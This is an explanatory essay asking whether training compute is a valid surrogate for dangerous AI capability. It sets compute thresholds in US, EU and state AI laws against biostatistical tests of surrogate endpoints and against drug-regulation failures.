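# Is training compute a valid surrogate for dangerous AI capability?

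## What are surrogate endpoints, and why did regulators choose training compute?

A company with a new drug for high blood pressure wants to show that the drug prevents strokes. Strokes are uncommon in any one year, even among people with high blood pressure, so a trial that counts them needs thousands of patients and several years. A trial that only measures blood pressure can finish in a few months with far fewer people. Drug regulators accept the shorter trial because, over several decades, long trials of different kinds of drug found that lowering blood pressure also lowers the rate of stroke.

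Blood pressure is a *surrogate endpoint* here, a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters because they can get it earlier or more cheaply. The outcome that matters, in this case stroke, is the *true endpoint*. The *treatment* is the intervention being tested, usually a drug, but it can also be a diet or an operation.

Governments face a similar problem in regulating AI models with *dangerous capability*, the ability to carry out severely harmful acts, such as biological or cyber attacks, or give substantial help with them. Nobody can test a model for this before it exists, and tests of a finished model are slow and open to dispute. So since 2023 the United States, the European Union and three American states have written rules based on *training compute*, the number of calculations that go into making a model, which is much easier to obtain. Compute has roughly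 the same role in these rules as blood pressure has in the drug trial. Biostatisticians have formal tests for whether a surrogate is valid, but no published study appears to have applied them to compute.

### What training compute is

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and training means running text through the model and adjusting the parameters so that it predicts the text better. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. It is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; the chip's performance would then be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler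 (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give an example: one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

One way to find a model's training compute is to count chips and hours like this. The other starts from the model itself and needs only two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

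A token is a piece of text, typically a short word or part of a longer one. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model predicts the next token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At full speed, this would take A100 chips about 190,000 chip-weeks, for example 19,000 chips for ten weeks. In practice it would take a good deal longer, since chips in a large cluster never run at full speed all the time. To reach 10^26 FLOP on the same text, the developer would need a model of about 1.1 trillion parameters.

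The formula approximates the compute used in the main training run. In some designs, only part of the model processes each token, so only that part is counted. Developers first train a model on a huge body of general text ("pre-training"), then refine it in later stages, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They report that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise capability by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. These later improvements can therefore raise capability a lot while adding little to training compute, which makes it harder to infer capability from compute.

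Most of the laws, by contrast, count the later stages too. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission that Heim also co-wrote, recommends counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to the parameters of the model that users get. The change of view within a year is understandable, since developers had begun to put much more effort into the later stages, but it means that "training compute" has no single agreed definition.

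The reason to expect a link between compute and capability is a set of findings called scaling laws. As developers train a model with more compute, its average error in predicting text it has not seen falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve. It is harder to forecast what a model with a given error can do.

### The laws and what they trigger

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, was the first rule anywhere to contain a compute threshold. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. By then the EU had adopted its AI Act, with a threshold of 10^25, and California's legislature had passed Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed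 with their own laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three state laws provision by provision, and they are very similar.

| Law | Compute line (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Notice to the federal government, safety-test results, a report on how the developer protects the model from theft | Revoked January 2025 |
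| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of "systemic risk", which the developer can rebut; notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties apply since August 2, 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Public report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, a published safety framework | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers must also register | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
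| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Registration from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | 10^26 | Audits of the leading developers twice a year | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

In the three states, a "large" developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Compute alone triggers only the lighter duties, mainly publishing a report and reporting serious incidents. A small company that trained a model with 10^26 operations would not have to meet the safety framework and audit requirements. The fines are modest for large developers, at up to $1 million in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

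None of these laws prohibits training a model above the compute threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes closest, by barring a large developer from developing, deploying or operating such a model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a matching rule. Both are registration requirements, so a developer that files the statement and pays its share of the costs may train a model of any size.

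The EU's rule differs from the American state laws in both its threshold and its legal effect. Crossing 10^25 creates a legal presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026), the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may then argue that its model is less capable than the leaders. The Commission can also move the threshold as technology changes. In medical terms, the EU allows a developer to overrule the surrogate with evidence on something closer to the true endpoint. The American state laws have no such step, so a model above 10^26 is a "frontier model" regardless of how it performs on tests of its abilities.

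The laws also differ in their endpoints. The EU's definition is relative and does not mention danger, so a model could meet it by matching the best in the world at translation and programming, yet be no use to a terrorist. The state laws come closer to specifying the harm. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. At least two steps separate compute from such a catastrophe. Compute must lead to capability, and capability must lead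 to harm, which also depends on who gets hold of the model and how well society can defend itself. Whether compute is a valid surrogate for dangerous capability depends only on the first step.

California's legislators knew the compute threshold might miss some dangerous models. In SB 53's opening findings, they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. New York's original RAISE Act tried to close one such gap by also covering distilled models, which learn from the outputs of another, usually stronger model, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026). The amendments of March 2026 dropped that provision in favour of California's wording.

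Federal law currently has no compute threshold. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23, 2026, Obernolte and others introduced a narrower bill based on it, the FRONTIER Act, whose requirements depend on the developer's size. They include independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Neither bill looked close to passing in the autumn. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in mid-September Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation, although in June he had signed an order setting up a voluntary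 government review of new frontier models.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler made the fullest early argument for using compute, and most of it concerns timing and measurement. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, because it has to decide how many chips to rent and for how long. This is why SB 53 can apply to anyone who "intends to use" enough computing power, and why Erben and colleagues can propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit the resources for a run, before there is a model to examine. Compute is also a simple count that is easy to calculate. Outsiders can check it too, since a cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and can confirm the figure without learning anything about the model's design.

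Compute on this scale is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities, start-ups and hobbyists and puts the duties on companies that can afford them. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the EU's threshold, from only 12 developers.

The alternatives do worse on these points. Heim and Koessler grant that direct tests of capability, or estimates of risk, would track danger more closely than compute does. But the tests need a finished or nearly finished model, and risk is even harder to estimate. The number of users, another candidate, is unknown until after release. Regulators have few other measures for deciding which training runs to watch while they are still in progress. Heim and Koessler therefore support using compute as a first filter, followed by closer examination, but reject it as a basis for deciding what safety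 measures a model ultimately needs.

These are good reasons to want a surrogate, but they do less to show that compute is a valid one. Blood pressure is also attractive in drug trials because it can be measured early and cheaply and is easy to check. Regulators rely on it, though, because long trials confirmed that drugs that lower blood pressure also reduce strokes.

The same emphasis appears in California law. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it must consider five factors: thresholds in other laws and standards, stakeholders' views, whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The department must also assess recent evidence and the scientific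 literature in general terms, but the list does not include how well the threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

The particular numbers were not validated either. The Center for Data Innovation, which favours lighter regulation, writes that the definitions have "no strong technical basis". That is harsh, since scaling laws give some basis for using compute at all, but the criticism is hard to answer for the choice of 10^26. When the executive order set that threshold, no model on the market had crossed it, so nobody could have checked whether models above it were more dangerous than models below. The first to cross it, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked.

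Two of Heim and Koessler's arguments for using compute bear on validity. The first is that compute tracks risk. According to scaling laws, more compute goes with lower prediction error, which tends to go with more capability, and more capable models can do more harm. The second is that compute is hard to circumvent, because a developer who trains with less of it will generally end up with a weaker model. These two claims need different evidence.

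### Predicting danger and controlling it

In medicine, a *prognostic marker* helps identify who is at risk, but a surrogate in the strict sense must also help judge a treatment. Grey hair predicts stroke because older people have more of both, but dyeing it doesn't prevent strokes, so it is only a prognostic marker. Blood pressure also predicts stroke, but it qualifies as a surrogate because, for most drugs that lower it, the reduction gives a decent indication of how much good the drug will do.

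The medical framework can be applied to AI with each model in place of a patient, training compute as the surrogate, and dangerous capability as the true endpoint. The treatment is anything that changes how a model is made or used, such as a legal cap on compute, a better training algorithm, distillation, or giving the model more computation while it answers questions. The fit is imperfect, mainly because no one assigns training methods to AI companies at random as trial doctors assign drugs to patients. The framework still lets us ask two questions separately.

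Training compute predicts danger if, among the models that developers actually build, those trained with more compute are more dangerous. That would be enough to justify using compute to decide which developers have to file reports, even if compute didn't cause the danger. Changes in this relationship over the years would matter little as long as someone kept adjusting the compute threshold.

Whether regulators can use compute to control capability depends on how capability responds when somebody changes the compute. Suppose a law capped training at 10^25 FLOP (no present law does), and the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model above had to cut its run by almost three quarters. Scaling laws predict a weaker model if nothing else changes. But the developer would have a strong incentive to compensate by finding a more efficient algorithm, training on the outputs of a stronger model,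 or letting the smaller model compute for longer on each question. If those methods recovered most of the lost capability, the cap would have lowered the surrogate but barely changed the true endpoint, even though compute predicted capability very well among earlier models.

Heim and Koessler limit their claim about circumvention to "a given model architecture and training algorithm". They also discuss improvements in algorithms, but class them as gradual progress in the field, not active circumvention. That distinction is reasonable for a reporting rule, but it makes no difference for a cap, because a more efficient algorithm weakens the cap just as much whether or not its developers meant to get around the law.

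Current laws use compute for prediction. Developers that cross the threshold face paperwork, tests and, in Illinois, an auditor. But a threshold used for prediction can also influence how much compute developers use. Reporting is a burden, so a developer whose next model would slightly exceed 10^25 might stay just below it and improve the model some other way. If many did so, models just under the threshold would be more capable than their compute suggests, and using the threshold would have made it a worse predictor. The strength of this incentive probably depends on the burden. For a company with billions in revenue, a transparency report is unlikely to justify redesigning a model, but a cap on compute would.

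## How do biostatisticians test whether a surrogate is valid?

Grey hair and blood pressure both predict stroke, but only blood pressure can serve as a surrogate for it. In the late 1980s, medical researchers mostly required a surrogate to correlate well with the true endpoint and have a plausible biological link to it. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued for a stricter requirement, that comparing treatments on the surrogate must lead to the right conclusion about how they compare on the true endpoint, because doctors run trials to compare treatments.

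Under Prentice's definition, a surrogate is valid if a test of whether two treatments differ in their effect on it is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true endpoint. A drug must therefore affect the true endpoint if and only if it affects the surrogate.

### The Prentice criteria

Most of the methods need only three symbols. Z is the treatment, equal to 1 for patients who get the new drug and 0 for those who don't. S is the surrogate and Y is the true endpoint. The expression f(Y) means the distribution of Y, which is how often each outcome occurs among all the patients. A vertical bar means "given", so f(Y | S) is the distribution of Y among patients with a particular value of S.

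Prentice wrote his conditions in terms of the rate at which patients die or fall ill over time. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, put them in a simpler form, as four criteria:

1. f(S | Z) ≠ f(S): the treatment changes the surrogate.
2. f(Y | Z) ≠ f(Y): the treatment changes the true endpoint.
3. f(Y | S) ≠ f(Y): the surrogate predicts the true endpoint.
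4. f(Y | S, Z) = f(Y | S): once the surrogate is known, the treatment tells us nothing more about the true endpoint.

The fourth criterion requires that, at every level of blood pressure, patients who took the drug have the same risk of stroke as patients who did not. For example, among all the patients in a trial whose blood pressure is 130 after a year, the two groups must have the same risk. If the patients on the drug have more strokes, the drug is doing harm that is not reflected in their blood pressure.

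The fourth criterion matters most because it leaves the treatment only one route to the true endpoint. In general,

f(Y | Z) = ∫ f(Y | S, Z) f(S | Z) dS

In this equation, the outcomes in a treatment group depend on how the surrogate is distributed in that group and what happens to patients at each value of the surrogate. Under the fourth criterion, f(Y | S, Z) equals f(Y | S), which is the same in both groups, so the treatment can affect Y only by changing the distribution of S. If it doesn't, the right-hand side is the same for both groups, and the treatment has no effect on Y.

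The reverse is less certain, because a drug can change the surrogate without changing the outcome even when the fourth criterion holds. Buyse and Molenberghs give an invented example in which the surrogate has three levels, and the risk of a bad outcome is 20%, 50% and 80% at those levels whether or not a patient gets the drug. In the control group, 10%, 60% and 30% of patients are at the three levels, compared with 30%, 20% and 50% in the treated group. The overall risk is 56% in both groups because the increase in patients at the best level offsets the increase at the worst. This cannot happen when a predictive surrogate has only two levels, because any change in the share of patients at each level then changes the overall risk.

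The criteria always refer to particular treatments. In Prentice's example, a record of how much people smoke could be a good surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of programmes that teach people not to smoke. It would be useless in a trial of a pill that prevents cancer in people who go on smoking, because the pill would work without changing the surrogate.

The fourth criterion is also hard to meet. Prentice considered whether trials of mammogram screening could use a diagnosis of "advanced" breast cancer as a surrogate for death from breast cancer. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that the cancers outside it almost never kill, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women would face the same risk of death after an advanced diagnosis. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how many surrogates would pass.

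For AI, the fourth criterion would require any two models with the same training compute to be equally dangerous, however their developers made them.

### Why a perfect correlation is not enough

Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, showed that a surrogate can correlate perfectly with the true endpoint and still give the wrong answer about a treatment. Suppose that higher values of the surrogate S and the true endpoint Y are both worse for patients, and that Y always equals S in the control group but twice S in the treated group, so the two are perfectly correlated within each group. If the treatment lowers the average of S from 10 to 6, the average of Y rises from 10 to 12. Researchers who measured only S would conclude that the treatment helps patients when it actually harms them.

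Baker and Kramer use adenomas, growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer, to explain how this could happen. Suppose 40 of every 100 untreated patients have an adenoma, and 8 of those 40 develop cancer. A new drug clears the adenomas of 20 patients, but only adenomas that would never have become cancerous. Now 20 patients have an adenoma, and the same 8 develop cancer. The drug has halved the surrogate, the number of patients with an adenoma, without preventing any cancers. Cancer risk among patients with an adenoma has doubled from 20% to 40%, so the fourth criterion fails. This is possible even if every bowel cancer starts as an adenoma.

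A perfect correlation does give the right answer if the relationship between S and Y is the same in both groups. Researchers can also allow for a difference between the groups if they know it accurately from earlier trials. Baker and Kramer think this rarely works, because each new treatment is likely to change the relationship in its own way.

### The proportion of the effect that a surrogate explains

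Researchers check the fourth criterion by estimating the treatment's effect on Y twice. They first compare the treated and control groups, which gives the total effect. They then compare treated and control patients who have the same value of S, which gives the adjusted effect. If the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on Y, the adjusted effect should be zero.

The trouble is that no trial can prove that an effect is exactly zero. An adjusted effect that is clearly different from zero counts against the surrogate. One that is not clearly different from zero might mean that the surrogate is good, or only that the trial was too small to tell. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, therefore proposed measuring how much of the effect the surrogate explains:

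proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect / total effect)

The proportion is 1 if adjusting for the surrogate makes the effect vanish, and 0 if adjusting makes no difference. Freedman and colleagues suggested accepting a surrogate only if researchers could show from the data that the proportion was above some minimum, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

They tried the measure on a trial of the cholesterol-lowering drug cholestyramine in 3,806 middle-aged men. Over an average of about seven years, 8.8% of the men on placebo and 6.9% of those on the drug had a heart attack or died of heart disease. The drug's effect on the logarithm of the odds of such an event was −0.261 in total and −0.131 after adjustment for cholesterol levels at one year, so lower cholesterol seemed to explain half of the benefit. But the 95% confidence interval for this proportion, roughly the range of values compatible with the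 data, ran from 0.07 to 5.91. Although the trial was large by ordinary standards, it could not distinguish a surrogate that explained 7% of the effect from one that explained all of it.

Freedman and colleagues concluded that the measure works well only when the total effect is at least four times its standard error, the typical size of the random error in the estimate. In the cholestyramine trial, the effect was about twice its standard error. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, reaching a ratio of four would have taken about 13,000 men. Even then, if a surrogate truly explained the whole effect, the trial would have about a 92% chance of showing that it explained more than half, but only a 25% chance of showing that it explained more than three quarters.

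Buyse and Molenberghs pointed out that researchers need a precise estimate of the treatment's effect on the true endpoint to estimate the proportion well, and that once they have it, they no longer need a surrogate for that treatment.

The "proportion" can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) reports a value of 1.34 for two large trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, which taken literally means that the surrogate explained 134% of the benefit. The surrogate was the time until the disease got worse, and the true endpoint was survival. The value exceeded 1 because chemotherapy with an extra drug seemed to lengthen survival overall, but seemed to shorten it slightly among patients whose disease had worsened after the same length of time.

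### The surrogate paradox

A small example shows why the proportion behaves so badly, and also how a surrogate can point in the wrong direction. Suppose higher values of Y are better, for instance more years of healthy life. A drug raises S by 1, and each unit of S raises Y by 1. But the drug also lowers Y directly by 2, through some side effect that S does not register. The total effect is then

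1 × 1 − 2 = −1

so the drug makes patients worse off by 1. The adjusted effect, which holds S constant, is −2. The proportion explained is

1 − (−2 / −1) = 1 − 2 = −1

or minus 100%. The effect through S is a gain of 1 and the total is a loss of 1, so dividing one by the other gives −1. The arithmetic is right, but the result isn't a proportion of anything.

Small changes in the side effect can change the proportion explained drastically. If the drug directly lowers Y by 0.9 instead of 2, the total effect is a gain of 0.1 and the proportion explained is 10. If the direct loss is 1.1, the total effect is a loss of 0.1 and the proportion is −10. If the direct loss is exactly 1, the total effect is zero and the proportion is undefined. These drugs differ only slightly, and an ordinary trial could easily mistake one for another.

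A few patients make the danger to a trial easier to see:

| | S for three patients | Y for the same patients | Average S | Average Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| With the drug | 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 1 |

Patients with a higher S do better within each group and tend to do better when the groups are combined. The drug raises S, but it does harm. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the true endpoint, but the treatment has a negative effect on the true endpoint. They showed that it can occur even with surrogates that satisfy several of the formal definitions statisticians had proposed.

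The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele suggested three questions for judging whether a surrogate might mislead in this way. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of how to validate measurements of the eye, recommends asking them alongside the statistical tests. One question is whether the treatment could harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as in the example above. Another is whether something else causes both the surrogate and the outcome, as age does with grey hair and stroke. In AI, a rich company can buy more computing power and also hire better researchers, so its models might be more capable partly because of the researchers.

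VanderWeele also asked whether the treatment might change the surrogate in some people while the surrogate affects the outcome in others. Suppose a drug raises the surrogate S by 3 in half of the patients, whose health outcome Y doesn't depend on S. In the other half, it lowers S by 1, and each one-unit drop in S lowers Y by one unit. Average S rises by 1, but average Y falls by 0.5, even though the drug has no side effects.

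A cap on training compute could produce a similar conflict if developers made up for the lost compute with better methods.

### Evidence from many trials

Buyse and Molenberghs wanted to replace the proportion explained because it mixes up how well the surrogate predicts a patient's outcome with how well the treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true endpoint. Their example was a trial of interferon in 190 people who were gradually losing their sight. The surrogate was losing at least two lines on an eye chart after six months, and the true endpoint was losing at least three lines after a year.

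Interferon was harmful. It roughly doubled the odds of both the surrogate (losing two lines of vision by six months) and the true endpoint (losing three lines by a year), so the two effects were almost the same size. Patients who met the surrogate also had about 19 times the odds of meeting the true endpoint. Both results made the surrogate look good, but the proportion of the treatment effect it explained was only 0.45, with a confidence interval from −0.30 to 4.35.

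Buyse and Molenberghs suggested reporting two quantities separately. The *individual-level association* is the link between S and Y among patients on the same treatment. The *relative effect* is the treatment's effect on Y divided by its effect on S. For interferon, this ratio was 0.94. Multiplying a later drug's effect on S by the ratio would predict its effect on Y. But a single trial provides only one pair of effects, so researchers have to assume that the same ratio holds for the next drug.

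With many trials, they can test that assumption. Buyse and colleagues describe patient j in trial i with two equations:

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + ε_Sij

Y_ij = μ_Yi + β_i Z_ij + ε_Yij

Here μ_Si and μ_Yi are the averages of the surrogate and the true endpoint in the control group of trial i. α_i and β_i are the treatment's effects on the surrogate and the true endpoint in that trial. The ε terms are the remaining differences between patients in the same trial and on the same treatment.

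The individual-level measure comes from those remaining differences:

R²_individual = σ_SY² / (σ_SS × σ_YY)

where σ_SS and σ_YY are the variances of ε_S and ε_Y, which measure how widely they are spread, and σ_SY is their covariance, which measures how far they move together. The result lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means that knowing a patient's surrogate is enough to predict that patient's outcome closely.

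The *trial-level association* comes from the treatment effects:

R²_trial = d_ab² / (d_aa × d_bb)

where d_aa is the variance of α_i from trial to trial, d_bb is the variance of β_i, and d_ab is their covariance. A value near 1 means that a treatment's effect on the surrogate is enough to predict its effect on the true endpoint. (A fuller version of this formula also uses the control group's average surrogate to help with the prediction.)

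Suppose four drugs raise S by 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. If they raise Y by 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, then R²_trial is 1, and a new drug that raises S by 3 should raise Y by 1.5. If the drugs instead raise Y by 1, 2, 2 and 1, then R²_trial is 0, and a drug's effect on S does not help predict which drug raises Y most. The individual-level measure could be 0.9 in both cases, meaning that patients with a higher S do much better than other patients on the same drug.

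In the ovarian cancer trials, the correlation between the time until the disease got worse and survival time was 0.94 after adjusting for treatment, which gives an R²_individual of about 0.89. The trial-level measure was harder to obtain because there were only four trials, so Buyse and colleagues treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate trial. Together with the two smaller trials, this gave them 50 units of 2 to 274 patients each.

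Buyse and colleagues argue that a surrogate is more convincing if the relationship between the two effects stays the same across trials that differ in their patients and in how treatments are given. The method still depends on the next treatment being similar to the earlier ones. A high R²_trial across fifty trials of one kind of chemotherapy is weak evidence about a drug that acts on tumours differently. Baker and Kramer add that researchers seldom have enough trials to use the method, and that its predictions can be very imprecise.

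Regulators would mainly want to know the individual-level association to judge whether compute predicts danger, but the trial-level association matters much more for whether they can control danger by controlling compute.

### How large an effect on the surrogate is large enough?

It is hard to know how to use an R²_trial of, say, 0.7, so *Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposed a more practical measure. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets researchers predict a nonzero effect on the true endpoint.

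To find the threshold, researchers plot the results of earlier trials, with each trial's effect on the surrogate (S) on the horizontal axis and its effect on the true endpoint (Y) on the vertical axis. They fit a line through the points and draw a band around it to show the uncertainty of a prediction for a new trial. The threshold is the effect on S at which the lower edge of the band rises above zero. Suppose the line predicts that Y improves half as much as S, and the band extends 0.2 on either side. If S improves by 0.2, the line predicts that Y will improve by 0.1, but the true effect could be anything from −0.1 to 0.3. S has to improve by more than 0.4 before the whole range is above zero.

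A doctor can compare this threshold with the improvements drugs achieve. If the threshold is 0.4, the surrogate is useful when good drugs usually improve it by 1, but not when the largest improvement ever seen is 0.3, even if R²_trial is fairly high. For compute, the equivalent would be the smallest cut in training compute that could be expected to reduce dangerous capability after developers had adjusted their methods.

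### Principal stratification

All of the methods so far that adjust for the surrogate have a weakness, because treatment has already affected the surrogate by the time it is measured. Suppose a drug lowers many patients' blood pressure to 130. Many treated patients at 130 would have had much higher pressure without the drug, while untreated patients at 130 have that pressure without it. The two groups may therefore differ in age, weight and other characteristics. A trial assigns treatment at random to make its groups comparable, and comparing only patients with the same surrogate value partly undoes that.

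In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed *principal stratification* as a way around the problem. Each patient has two possible values of the surrogate, S(1) with the treatment and S(0) without it, and two possible outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0). Frangakis and Rubin grouped patients by the pair S(0) and S(1). The treatment a patient gets does not change that pair, so treated and untreated patients within a group remain comparable.

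*Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on why good surrogates are difficult to find, explains that with a good surrogate, the treatment should have little or no effect on the true endpoint among patients whose surrogate it would not change (those with S(0) = S(1)). It should have an effect among patients whose surrogate it would change. The requirement that a treatment can affect the outcome only in patients whose surrogate it also affects is called *causal necessity*.

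No one can see which group a patient belongs to. Each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so a trial shows S(1) or S(0) but never both. Suppose the surrogate is whether a patient's tumour shrinks, and the drug never prevents a tumour from shrinking. In a trial, tumours shrink in 30% of untreated patients and 50% of treated ones. Then 30% of patients would see their tumours shrink with or without the drug, 20% only with it, and 50% in neither case.

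But a treated patient whose tumour has shrunk could belong to the 30% or to the 20%. If such patients live for two years on average, that average covers both groups, and researchers cannot work out each group's average from the trial without further assumptions. They would need the separate averages to learn whether the drug lengthens life in patients whose tumours would have shrunk anyway. A larger trial would not help, because it still would not show what would have happened to the same patients under the other treatment.

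AI models are easier to study than patients in this respect because a developer can train a small model twice from the same starting point, once with an old method and once with a new one, and test both versions. But few developers would pay to train one of the largest models a second time just to compare the two methods.

### What regulators accept

Drug regulators have to make decisions before all of this evidence is in, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) sort surrogates into three categories by how much clinical evidence supports them. A *candidate* surrogate is still under evaluation. A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a "strong mechanistic and/or epidemiologic rationale" (quoted in AgencyIQ's *Surrogate endpoints*) but not enough clinical data to be validated. A *validated* surrogate has both the rationale and the clinical data.

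A surrogate's category determines which kind of drug approval it can support. According to the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary shared by the FDA and NIH, a drug that treats a serious disease and offers a meaningful advantage over existing treatments can get accelerated approval based on a reasonably likely surrogate. The company has to run confirmatory trials after the drug goes on sale. A validated surrogate can support ordinary approval.

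A validated surrogate is valid only for a particular *context of use*, meaning a stated purpose with a given kind of treatment and patient. The NIH cites a fall in uric acid as a validated surrogate for improvement in gout symptoms, and the level of one antibody as a validated surrogate for protection against a first hepatitis B infection. The FDA has approved vaccines based on this antibody level, but that does not make it a valid surrogate for drugs that treat people who already have the virus.

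Validity can also vary among patients who get the same treatment. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* proposes a way to identify the kinds of patient for whom a surrogate is strong enough to rely on and tries it on two measures of blood sugar.

Using compute to predict dangerous capability and using it to control that capability are separate contexts of use. A change in training methods may also create a new context, as a new class of drug does in medicine.

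Medical researchers now have guidelines for reporting trials that rely on surrogates. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* covers trial plans, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* covers published results. Both extend standard checklists for clinical trials and summarise the main methods of validation. They describe Prentice's criteria, which they count as three instead of four, as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. That seems fair, because the fourth criterion states clearly what a surrogate should do, but a trial that fails to refute it still doesn't quite confirm it.

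Applied to training compute, the tests would require the following:

| Test | What it would require of training compute |
|---|---|
| Prentice's fourth criterion | Models with the same compute are equally dangerous, whatever methods their developers used |
| Proportion explained | A change in how developers make models has a large, precisely measured effect on dangerous capability, and most of that effect disappears when comparing models with equal compute |
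| Individual-level R² | Among models made in similar ways, compute closely predicts dangerous capability |
| Trial-level R² | Across many interventions, such as caps and new algorithms, the change in compute closely predicts the change in dangerous capability |
| Surrogate threshold effect | Some achievable cut in compute is large enough to predict a fall in dangerous capability |
| Principal stratification | Interventions that would leave a model's compute unchanged would also leave its dangerous capability unchanged |
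| Context of use | Separate evidence supports each purpose, such as deciding who must report or limiting capability, and each new way of making models |

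## How have surrogates misled medical regulators?

Regulators often relied on surrogates before anyone ran the tests described above. Some of the drugs they approved this way did nothing for patients, and a few killed them. Other surrogates worked very well. The differences between the surrogates that failed and those that worked can help anyone decide how far to trust training compute.

### Four ways a surrogate can fail

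Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, described four causal pathways by which a surrogate can give the wrong answer:

1. The surrogate is not on the path to the outcome. Something else causes both, as age causes both grey hair and strokes, so changing the surrogate achieves nothing.
2. The disease has other paths to the outcome, and the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate. The surrogate improves a lot and the patient improves little.
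3. The treatment works through a path that bypasses the surrogate. The outcome changes while the surrogate stays the same.
4. The treatment has effects of its own, unrelated to the disease, which can cancel its benefit or turn it into harm.

Several of these pathways can operate at once. Most of the famous failures involve pathways 1, 2 and 4, which make a drug look better than it is. Pathway 3 can make a good drug look ineffective. Fleming and DeMets give the example of interferon gamma for chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder in which white blood cells cannot kill certain microbes. In a trial of 128 patients, 14 of the 63 on interferon had a serious infection, compared with 30 of the 65 on placebo. Yet the drug had no detectable effect on the obvious surrogate, which was how well the white cells killed bacteria. A short trial that measured only that surrogate would have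 led doctors to discard a treatment that worked.

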